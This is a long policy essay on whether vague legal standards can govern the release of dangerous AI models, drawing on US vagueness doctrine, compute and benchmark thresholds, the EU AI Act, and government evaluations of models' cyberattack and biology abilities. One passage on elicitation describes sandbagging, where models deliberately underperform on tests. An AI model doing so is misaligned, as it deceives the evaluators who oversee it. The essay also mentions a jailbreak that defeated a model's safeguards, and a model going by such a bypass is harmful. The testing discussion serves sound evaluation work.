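Murder is traditionally defined as killing with "malice aforethought", though the killer needn't feel malice or plan the killing. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, a reckless killing is murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and the jury has to decide how much indifference is extreme.

In *Nash v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1913, turpentine executives faced charges of conspiring to restrain trade under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Judges had read the Act as forbidding only undue restrictions on competition. The executives objected that an honest man might go to prison because a jury disagreed with him about what was undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the vague law using murder as an example.

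Holmes replied that "the law is full of instances" in which a man's fate depends on whether he judges a matter of degree the same way a jury later does. Someone who drives furiously into a crowd and kills a person might be guilty of murder, however little he expected the death. If he had only driven negligently down a street, he might get off with manslaughter or less.

The Sherman Act is a better comparison for AI than murder is. When a driver has killed someone, the vague terms mostly determine how serious his crime was, and he already knew he mustn't drive into crowds. In competition law, a vague term can determine whether a company did anything wrong at all, because the law normally encourages companies to cut prices. Releasing a powerful model is likewise lawful and often useful, unless somebody judges the danger too great. The murder example shows that juries can grade danger, but a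 developer wants to know whether it may release its model at all.

Holmes accepted the vague law but still overturned the executives' convictions, because the jury might have relied on the wrong facts. The trial judge had allowed it to convict on any one of several alleged methods. One of these was giving rosin a false grade, which on its own was only cheating and didn't prove a conspiracy to restrain trade. When an official declares an "unacceptable risk" and gives no facts, as Lutnick did in June, nobody can check whether the decision rests on the right ones.

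### When a law is too vague

Under the *void for vagueness* doctrine, American courts strike down a criminal law if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it gives so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The doctrine rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

*Johnson v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, concerned wording close to what officials now use about AI. A federal statute imposed a longer sentence for illegal gun possession on anyone with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. "Violent felony" included any crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson received 15 years, partly because he had once been caught with a short-barrelled shotgun. The Court held that the clause was too vague to enforce.

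The phrase "serious potential risk" was only part of the problem. Earlier decisions required judges to ignore what a defendant had actually done, imagine the "ordinary case" of his crime, and estimate how dangerous that would be. Judges also had no measure of how much risk was enough. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but that together they left judges guessing. In general, he did not doubt laws that apply a term such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and he quoted Holmes's remark in *Nash* in support of such laws.

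A finding about an AI model could have the same two faults. An agency that tests a model has facts about it, such as which attacks it completed and which safeguards failed. But the risk also depends on what unknown people would do with the model, which the agency has to imagine. The justices had a similar problem with the shotgun. They didn't know whether to count only the chance that it would go off by accident, or also the chance that its owner would later use it in a crime. Scalia asked, "How remote is too remote?" and found no answer in the statute.

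Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result but thought the clause was workable, considered the risk too remote if nobody would get hurt unless the offender made a further choice to do harm. Applied to AI, this test would exclude almost every danger from misuse, because a terrorist always has to make such a choice. It would leave little except models that cause harm on their own. Few governments would accept so narrow a threshold, so they need another way to tie their estimates of misuse to facts. Evidence that criminals already use similar models for the same purpose would help.

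Hart's core of clear cases isn't enough to save a vague criminal law. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices for food even though, as Scalia later remarked, charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely violate it. Some supposedly clear cases also turn out to be doubtful. Scalia pointed out that Connecticut's offence of rioting in prison, which sounds violent, could cover a food fight in the cafeteria. "Can hack into computers" might turn out to be just as broad once an official looks at what a test required.

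The justices in *Cohen Grocery* also did not relax the test because of war. They put the question of whether the country was at war "out of view" and considered only whether the law was certain enough. An official could not defend a vague criminal law on AI just by insisting that national security was at stake. The doctrine also applies beyond prison sentences. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a similar clause as used in immigration law.

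Courts accept more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that a business can look up the law before it acts and may be able to ask the authorities what an unclear term means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil, and less when a law threatens free speech.

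Courts would probably apply the more lenient vagueness test to a law on releasing frontier models if it relied on civil penalties. They would apply a stricter test if the law carried prison sentences for developers, or if judges came to treat publishing a model's parameters as speech.

### Acting before the harm

The biggest difference between a murder trial and a decision to hold back a model is that the jury judges something that has already happened. The official has to judge what would happen if the public got the model, and may never find out whether the decision was right.

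The law sometimes lets the government act before any harm occurs. The wire fraud statute covers people who intend to devise a scheme to defraud, even if they caused no loss. In *Nash*, Holmes held that the government could punish a conspiracy to restrain trade without proving that the conspirators had done anything to carry it out. tsvibt imagines a company that hires nuclear scientists with the express goal of blowing up a city, and presumes that the authorities would shut it down well before anyone tried to smuggle uranium.

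In these examples, though, somebody plans to do wrong, and a court can look for evidence of the plan. AI developers usually have no such plan. European data protection law is a closer comparison, because regulators can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. They check the security the company has now and don't have to predict a particular break-in. Officials could likewise check facts about a model, such as whether it completes a certain attack in a test or whether a known trick defeats its safeguards. They would still have to forecast what people would do with the model, but less of the decision would depend on that forecast.

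An order to hold back a model is also easier to undo than a criminal punishment, since a wrongly convicted person can't get back years spent in prison. Users regained access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks. This is a reason to accept a vaguer trigger for a short delay than for a criminal conviction, but it weakens as the delay gets longer, especially if defenders need the model to repair their systems.

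### Precedent and intent

Judges interpreting the word "defraud" can draw on centuries of decisions, but there is no such record for dangerous AI models. In *Kousisis*, old cases gave the justices a basis for their arguments, though they didn't settle whether fraud requires a financial loss. The majority went back to an 1840 case from Maine about a man who had passed off another horse as "the Charley", and still had to reckon with courts that had disagreed on the question.

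Every vague law starts without precedents of its own. The Sherman Act was only 23 years old when Holmes upheld it, although it drew on older law about restraint of trade. A law's age matters less than whether each decision makes the next one easier to predict. The Supreme Court struck down the clause in *Johnson* because this hadn't happened. After nine years and four earlier Supreme Court decisions, lower courts still disagreed about which factors to consider.

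The same test would suit "serious risk to national security". The threshold isn't working if outsiders can't predict the tenth decision under it any better than they could predict the first.

Fraud also requires dishonest intent, which makes the vagueness easier to accept, because someone who set out to cheat can hardly complain that the law's limits were unclear. Developers, though, generally don't intend their models to do harm. Holmes noted that the law of murder did not always require intent either, since a man might have to answer with his life for consequences that he "neither intended nor foresaw". But the jury in such a case judged the danger by common experience, given the circumstances the man knew about.

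Everyone knows what can happen when a car drives into a crowd, but people have no comparable experience of what happens when millions of strangers get a model that can write code for cyberattacks. If a government wanted to punish developers for releasing dangerous models, it could at least judge them by what their own tests had shown, since they knew the results. Intent matters much less if the government only delays a release without accusing anyone of a crime.

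### Notice

Developers can fairly object that they don't know in advance what the government will consider too dangerous. In criminal law, this objection matters because the state might punish people for an act they couldn't have known was a crime.

A government that reviews models before release can mostly avoid that injustice. Once an official orders a developer to hold back a model, the developer knows what it mustn't do and risks a penalty only if it disobeys. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave clear instructions, even though its reasons were poor. Anthropic therefore had clearer notice than the turpentine executives in *Nash*, who had to wait for a jury to tell them whether they had broken the law.

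But an order that arrives when the model is finished comes too late to help the developer plan. The reasoning in *Hoffman Estates* partly answers this objection, because frontier developers have lawyers and testers, often know more about their models than the government does, and can ask under the June order whether a model would qualify for review. Officials could also publish examples of models they had cleared or held back, with their reasons, which would give developers some guidance even without an exact definition.

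The vagueness of fraud and murder laws doesn't justify a secret threshold, so officials would have to defend the secrecy on other grounds. "Extreme indifference to the value of human life" is vague, but anyone can read the phrase, look at past cases and make a decent guess about what a jury would think. A developer that hasn't seen the NSA's classified benchmark has no such basis for a guess, even if the benchmark is precise.

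### Favouritism

Vague terms also make it easier for officials to favour their friends. An official can approve one company's model, hold back a similar model from a company that has criticised the government, and call both decisions a matter of judgement. Holmes saw a related danger in the Sherman Act, which he thought called for "conscience and circumspection in prosecuting officers". The Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors still have substantial discretion over how they use the fraud statutes.

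Precise laws don't prevent favouritism either. Anyone who drives at 62 miles an hour where the limit is 60 has broken the law, but the police still choose whom to stop. So favouritism is arguably a reason to put checks on officials rather than to have no law. This is a good argument for fraud, because a prosecutor who wants a conviction at trial has to present evidence in open court and persuade a jury, and the defendant can appeal.

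The comparison with fraud is less convincing for the American decisions about AI in 2026, which had few of the checks that prosecutors face. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so there may never be enough cases to reveal a pattern of bias. The comparison can't reassure anyone about favouritism, in Anthropic's case or any other, unless officials who judge AI models face similar checks.

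### The case for measurable triggers

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that vague definitions would make a ban on AGI useless. It criticizes proposals that define AGI as something like "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction". The lawyer argues that a ban defined by an outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, and by then nobody would be left to enforce it.

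The lawyer also replies to tsvibt that society can survive a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. The lawyer argues that companies would work right up to the edge of a loose ban, as multinationals do when they avoid tax, and that "we cannot afford an AGI ban that is '80% avoided'". The lawyer expects an AGI ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from marketing certain harmful systems but relies mainly on fines and still lets companies build those systems internally.

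The lawyer proposes banning the steps that make a catastrophe possible, as nuclear agreements do. Those agreements use measurable thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds based on capability evaluations, limits on autonomy, or a demonstrated ability to replicate, deceive or seize resources. A company that crossed a threshold would be liable even if it had not been careless.

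The point about timing is right for a ban triggered by the catastrophe itself, but not for a threshold based on risk. Officials can ask whether a model could cause a disaster before one happens. Dangerous driving is likewise an offence even if there is no crash, so the police don't have to wait for one.

The point about mistakes also applies to precise lines. If one mistake could be fatal, it doesn't matter whether an official misjudged a vague standard or a dangerous model fell just below an exact threshold. The tax example also somewhat weakens the lawyer's argument, because companies that avoid tax can use audited books to prove they followed the letter of the law. A reader working in Tokyo commented on the essay that Japan's tax authority deals with avoidance more strictly by keeping its lines ambiguous and deciding for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. The authority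 publishes answers to companies' questions, but these don't bind it if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith.

The reader conceded that this approach could lead to corruption and instability, but thought the authority's professionalism prevented both. This is one person's account, and the method would be harder to copy in a country where companies didn't trust the officials.

Some of the lawyer's own triggers are also less exact than they sound. A kilogram of plutonium is the same everywhere, but whether a model can "deceive" depends on what testers count as deception, how often it must happen and how hard they may push the model towards it, so they would again be applying a standard. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, but the lawyer expects companies to game that too.

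The lawyer's objection is stronger when the penalties are severe. If a government wants to punish companies that haven't been careless, with fines too large to treat as a cost of doing business, it should tell them precisely where the threshold is. Rival countries that agree to limit AI will also want a threshold that inspectors can measure. But a government that only asks for 30 days to examine a model needs much less precision, because a false alarm delays the developer by a month at most and the examination gives officials new facts. A vague threshold is good enough for deciding which models to examine, but officials should have a much more definite basis for ordering a recall.

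## Could a measurable number replace judgement?

A number might seem to give a recall the more definite basis it needs. Developers can plan around a published number, and an official with a grudge can't easily manipulate it. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested measuring the computing power that goes into a model, the money behind it, its test scores, and the deaths or damage it might cause.

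### Training compute

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters through an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Each step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a *floating-point operation*, and the total number used in training is the model's *training compute*. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion operations, or roughly 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros).

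President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Trump later rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training an AI model. Companies that planned to exceed it had to tell the government, explain how they would reduce the hazards, and share the results of tests for biological, cyber and other dangers, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts. They did not have to run any particular test or report that a particular ability had emerged. The threshold determined which companies had to report, but not which test results would be too dangerous.

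The threshold in force under the European Union's AI Act is ten times lower. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The model then counts as one with *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties. Nothing special happens to a model at either figure, and the tenfold gap between them suggests how much freedom the drafters had in choosing them.

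Compute still has advantages as a measure, which Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI set out in their submission to a California working group, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, and developers can't easily get round a compute threshold. Most developers also know which side of the threshold they will be on, because models often differ in compute by a factor of ten. Any exact threshold is a little arbitrary, in the same way that setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour rather than 66 is.

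Compute is an unreliable measure of ability because the same amount produces more capable models as training methods improve. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, noted in its *Recommendations*, written while Biden's order was in force, that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. This is stronger evidence against using parameter counts than against using compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. By the rule of thumb, each took somewhat less than 10^24 operations. But Meta still got a better model for slightly less compute, and it is much cheaper to run.

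Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. That works well enough if one company makes both models, but a company that distils a rival's model by sending it millions of questions may have no idea how much compute the rival used.

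The European total leaves out computation at run time, because the count stops at deployment. Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. Weil and colleagues reply that, for any fixed amount of run-time computation, the model with more training compute still tends to perform better. This is a good reason to rank models by training compute, but an official can't learn from a model's rank what it can do.

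Thresholds based on model size or computing power work worst for specialised models. NTIA noted that some tools for designing biological molecules had only hundreds of millions of parameters, and that a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video.

### Money

Some lawmakers have set thresholds in money as well as compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Its successor, SB 53, imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

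The cost of training a model is fairly easy to audit, but it depends on prices as well as on the model's ability. When chips get cheaper, $100 million buys a more capable model. Weil and colleagues point out that the final draft of SB 1047 provided no way to update its thresholds except to adjust them for inflation. That adjustment would have raised the dollar threshold when cheaper computing was already making it too high.

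Revenue describes the company rather than the model, so a revenue threshold could catch a harmless model from a firm that earns billions from advertising and miss a dangerous one from a start-up with rich investors and no customers. Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds to thresholds based on the developer, though they would consider exempting small businesses from some duties. Revenue is a sensible guide to which companies can afford the paperwork and how large a fine must be to matter to a large company. European fines in this field can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

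### Benchmark scores

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, so it measures ability more directly than compute or money does. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, includes a proposal for the EU to combine scores from several benchmarks, such as GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A statistical method would set the weight of each test. The enforcement authority would then choose a reference model and use it to set the threshold, weighing legal, policy and risk considerations. The authority would therefore still have to judge what level of capability is too high, and the formula would apply that judgement consistently.

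The proposal also calls for an update every six months, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Once all the leading models score close to full marks, the test no longer shows which is more capable, and a threshold of 90%, for example, catches every new model whether it is dangerous or not. Scores can rise quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o1 model scored 2% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and its successor o3 scored 25% only months later. Both are old models now. If a legislature had written 25% into a bill as a sign of extraordinary ability, that score might have become ordinary before the bill passed.

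A high score doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. A model that answers graduate physics questions may be no use to a terrorist. Even on a test of hacking, such as the NSA's classified benchmark, a model that scores 80% but is available only to ten vetted security firms could easily be less dangerous than one that scores 60% and that anyone can download.

### Deaths and damage

Other laws set numerical thresholds for harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The federal FRONTIER Act has almost the same figures, and New York's RAISE Act also relies on casualties and property damage. These thresholds are useful because they exclude minor harms such as embarrassing chatbot replies and petty fraud. After a disaster, investigators can also check whether a threshold was met by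 adding up the casualties and damage.

Before a release there is nothing to count, so an official has to estimate how likely a disaster is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a serious criminal group will use a new model against a hospital network. She puts the chance that the model turns a failed attack into a successful one at 1 in 20, and the chance that a successful attack kills more than 50 people at 1 in 50. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. If each of her guesses is too low by a factor of five, the true figure is 1 in 80. If each is five times too high, it is 1 in 1.25 million. Few people would treat a model with the first risk like a model with the second, and the analyst may have no good way to tell which one she has.

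Engineers make this kind of calculation for nuclear plants. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a possible accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method doesn't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model is used in open-ended settings and can fail or be useful to an attacker in ways nobody has listed.

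Researchers have proposed adapting it by estimating the probability of each step in a detailed scenario, or by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts revise as evidence comes in. Both methods depend heavily on experts' guesses where data is missing. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best method, and note that SB 53 and the AI Act largely leave the choice open. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. The figure of 50 deaths therefore specifies a harm to worry about but gives officials little help in predicting it.

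### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Developers know their models best, so a government could look for better numbers in their documents. Many have published *safety frameworks*, policies that describe which abilities would worry them and how they would respond. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues, of the organisation SaferAI, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They marked 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

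The frameworks were especially weak at setting measurable thresholds. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the abilities that would trigger a response. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift would qualify. None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

The figures that companies did give differed widely. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company combined the size of a harm with its probability to say how much risk it would accept. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up its own development was unusually concrete. It would be met if progress equal to that from o1 to o3 took a fifth of the time such progress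 took in 2024, and this pace lasted for several months.

These marks measure what companies had written down in 2025, not how carefully they behaved, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. A company may also keep its wording vague to leave itself room to release a product. But even companies that employ many of the world's leading AI researchers had mostly not found numbers they were willing to commit to, and a legislature is unlikely to do much better by drafting more carefully. If a company has promised to act on "meaningful uplift", a regulator must decide what that means before it can fine the company for breaking its promise.

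### How the European Union combines a number with judgement

The AI Act uses numbers to start an inquiry and lets officials depart from them. The European Commission first has to determine whether a model is general-purpose. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says it is not feasible to list every ability such a model must have, so it sets a rough test: the model took more than 10^23 operations to train, and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

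The officials called compute an "imperfect proxy" and allowed exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an exceptionally versatile model below the threshold can be. They had also changed the figure after a public consultation, because the smaller models among their examples came from universities and other non-commercial groups that they didn't think the law should cover.

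Under the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands unless it persuades the Commission. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on what the model can do.

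The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the main test is meant to catch. It must publish a list of the models it classes this way. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission has indicated that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

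A classified model can still be put on the market, but its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Officials base those later decisions on what they learn about the model.

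### Two invented models

Suppose a developer used outdated methods, poor data and 3 × 10^25 operations to train a large chatbot called Ox. Ox can do many things, but less well than most of its free competitors, and it can't do anything dangerous. The law still presumes that Ox poses a systemic risk, because its training used three times the threshold number of operations.

The developer can contest this, but it may have to do so before the model is finished. The drafters expected developers to know in advance that they would cross the line, because training takes considerable planning, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. The developer must submit its arguments with its notification, so it may have to rely on results from smaller models. If its arguments fail, it will waste money on tests and paperwork, but customers will still be able to use Ox.

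Ox might even stay on the list because of its reach, whatever its abilities. Reach is one of the Annex XIII criteria, and the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. A study for the Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, gives the example of a biased model that becomes a problem because so many people use it. Wide use may be a good reason to regulate Ox, but it has little to do with national security.

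Suppose a small model called Wasp took 10^22 operations to train and is superb at suggesting genetic changes that make a virus spread more easily. Its training compute is a thousand times below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission apparently can't designate it, because that power covers only general-purpose models and Wasp is too narrow to be one. This method therefore misses Wasp, although another law might cover it.

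Suppose Wasp's developer uses 5 × 10^23 operations to build a broader version that can also hold a conversation, write code and operate laboratory software. The total is still 20 times below the line, but the Commission could now designate the model. The criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, and officials could also point to the model's autonomy and tools. They would still have to decide whether a model that matches the best models in biology but is worse at everything else has "equivalent" abilities. A developer that doesn't think its model has high-impact capabilities also has no reason to notify anyone, so the Commission would depend on its own staff or the scientific panel to spot the danger.

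### What numbers are good for

A government that relied on compute alone would withdraw Ox and ignore Wasp. Compute therefore works better as a reason to examine a model than as a reason to clear or ban one. Weil and colleagues recommend much the same approach, with compute as the first filter and capability evaluations to follow. A government also needs a way to catch specialised models like Wasp, such as a rule to examine any model trained to design pathogens, whatever its size.

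Numbers can also help decide when to test a model again. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever *effective compute*, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better algorithms, had doubled. Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. To set such a threshold, a company only had to believe that the old test results might no longer hold, not that the increase made a model dangerous.

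Any numerical threshold will need revision. Weil and colleagues suggest fixed review dates, a body with the expertise to make changes, and a clause limiting the law to the most advanced or most dangerous models, so that officials can't gradually extend it to ordinary chatbots. The AI Act already directs the Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

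For a recall, officials could commit to numbers that measure the danger more directly. NTIA proposed that the government choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each one, and prepare possible responses in advance. For a model like Fable 5, an indicator might be how often a known jailbreak produces a working attack that older models can't produce. If officials had published a threshold for that before June 2026, Anthropic could have tested Amazon's bypass against it, and the two sides would have been arguing about a measurement. Crossing the threshold would only have led the government to consider acting, since officials would still have had to judge how much harm the attack could do.

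## What can government testing show?

An indicator of that kind is useful only if agencies such as UK AISI and CAISI can measure it. Their testers choose a threat, build a task that stands in for it, and try to get the model to perform that task as well as it can. They compare the result with what people can already do using other tools, and try to break the model's safeguards. Someone must then judge what the result means outside the laboratory. A mistake at any of these steps can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

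### Choosing a threat and building a task

"Cyberattack" is too broad a category to test, so testers need a specific task that an attacker would want done and a way to tell whether the model has done it. UK AISI started with short puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many, moving from machine to machine for hours or weeks.

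To test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

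A month later the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial machinery.

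In biology, the easiest test is a set of questions. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on UK AISI's biology questions, and frontier models now do far better. But AISI warns that knowledge alone falls well short of the support a trained researcher could give in a laboratory. AISI also tests whether models can plan experiments and work out why they failed. These tests are better, but they still don't involve a person trying to do the laboratory work.

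### Getting the model's best performance

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have had bad instructions, poor tools or too little time. Testers call ruling out those other explanations *elicitation*. Results also depend heavily on how much text, counted in tokens, the model may read and write during an attempt. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

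The institute allows only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it says that this limit understates what they can do. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When the testers removed the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. An official who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model couldn't reliably do the sixth task.

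Models might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it. No elicitation method can prove that a better one doesn't exist, so testers can sensibly treat a success as a minimum measure of the model's ability and report every failure with the effort they made. They can also plot performance against spending. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a bigger budget would probably have changed the result.

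Good elicitation can overstate what most criminals could do with a model, because UK AISI's engineers are much better than they are at drawing out its capabilities. A novice who doesn't know what to ask will get less out of the same model.

### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts suggest a success rate of about 30%, but ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Statisticians conventionally treat any true rate between about 7% and 65% as compatible with this result, and call that range a 95% confidence interval. The model would have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding three or more times if its true rate were 7%, and about the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times if it were 65%.

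The newer version's 6 in 10 gives an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The improvement from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the newer version is better, though its success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it is. UK AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The difference between that and the later 3 is too small to be meaningful.

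These wide intervals matter less if the question is whether a model can do something at all, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would give a roughly even chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the attacker might not get ten tries.

A run of failures can only put an upper limit on how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 60 times out of 60. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. That is unlikely but plausible, so the testers can rule out only rates much above 5%. Dividing three by the number of failures gives the approximate limit. Showing that a model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

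All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers gave the model the same poor instructions 60 times, they learned mostly about the instructions. More attempts also can't make up for having only one target. A thousand runs against The Last Ones would give a very precise success rate for that target, but no direct information about the model's success rate against a hospital.

### A trial with real people

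A trial with human participants measures uplift most directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five stand-in tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

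The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that AI gives novices no help. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and also with AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to around 12%, so the trial can't rule out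 an effect of that size.

The rest of the data weakly suggests a modest benefit. In the cell culture task (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it does suggest that an enormous effect is unlikely.

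Hong and colleagues also found that participants struggled to get accurate answers, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. These findings fit the worry that novices don't know what to ask, and are a reason not to infer much about amateurs from a model's exam scores. They also suggest that the result will go out of date as the models improve and people get better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

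The British government was more confident in its summary of two years of testing by UK AISI. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, said that AI systems were helping non-experts with laboratory work previously out of their reach. Both findings can be right, since a model may help people with particular tasks without enabling them to complete a long series of tasks. An official worried about pathogens would need to know which of the two the testers had measured.

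### Is the same help already available?

Testers can compare a model with its rivals, which is much quicker than comparing how people perform with and without it. In July, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

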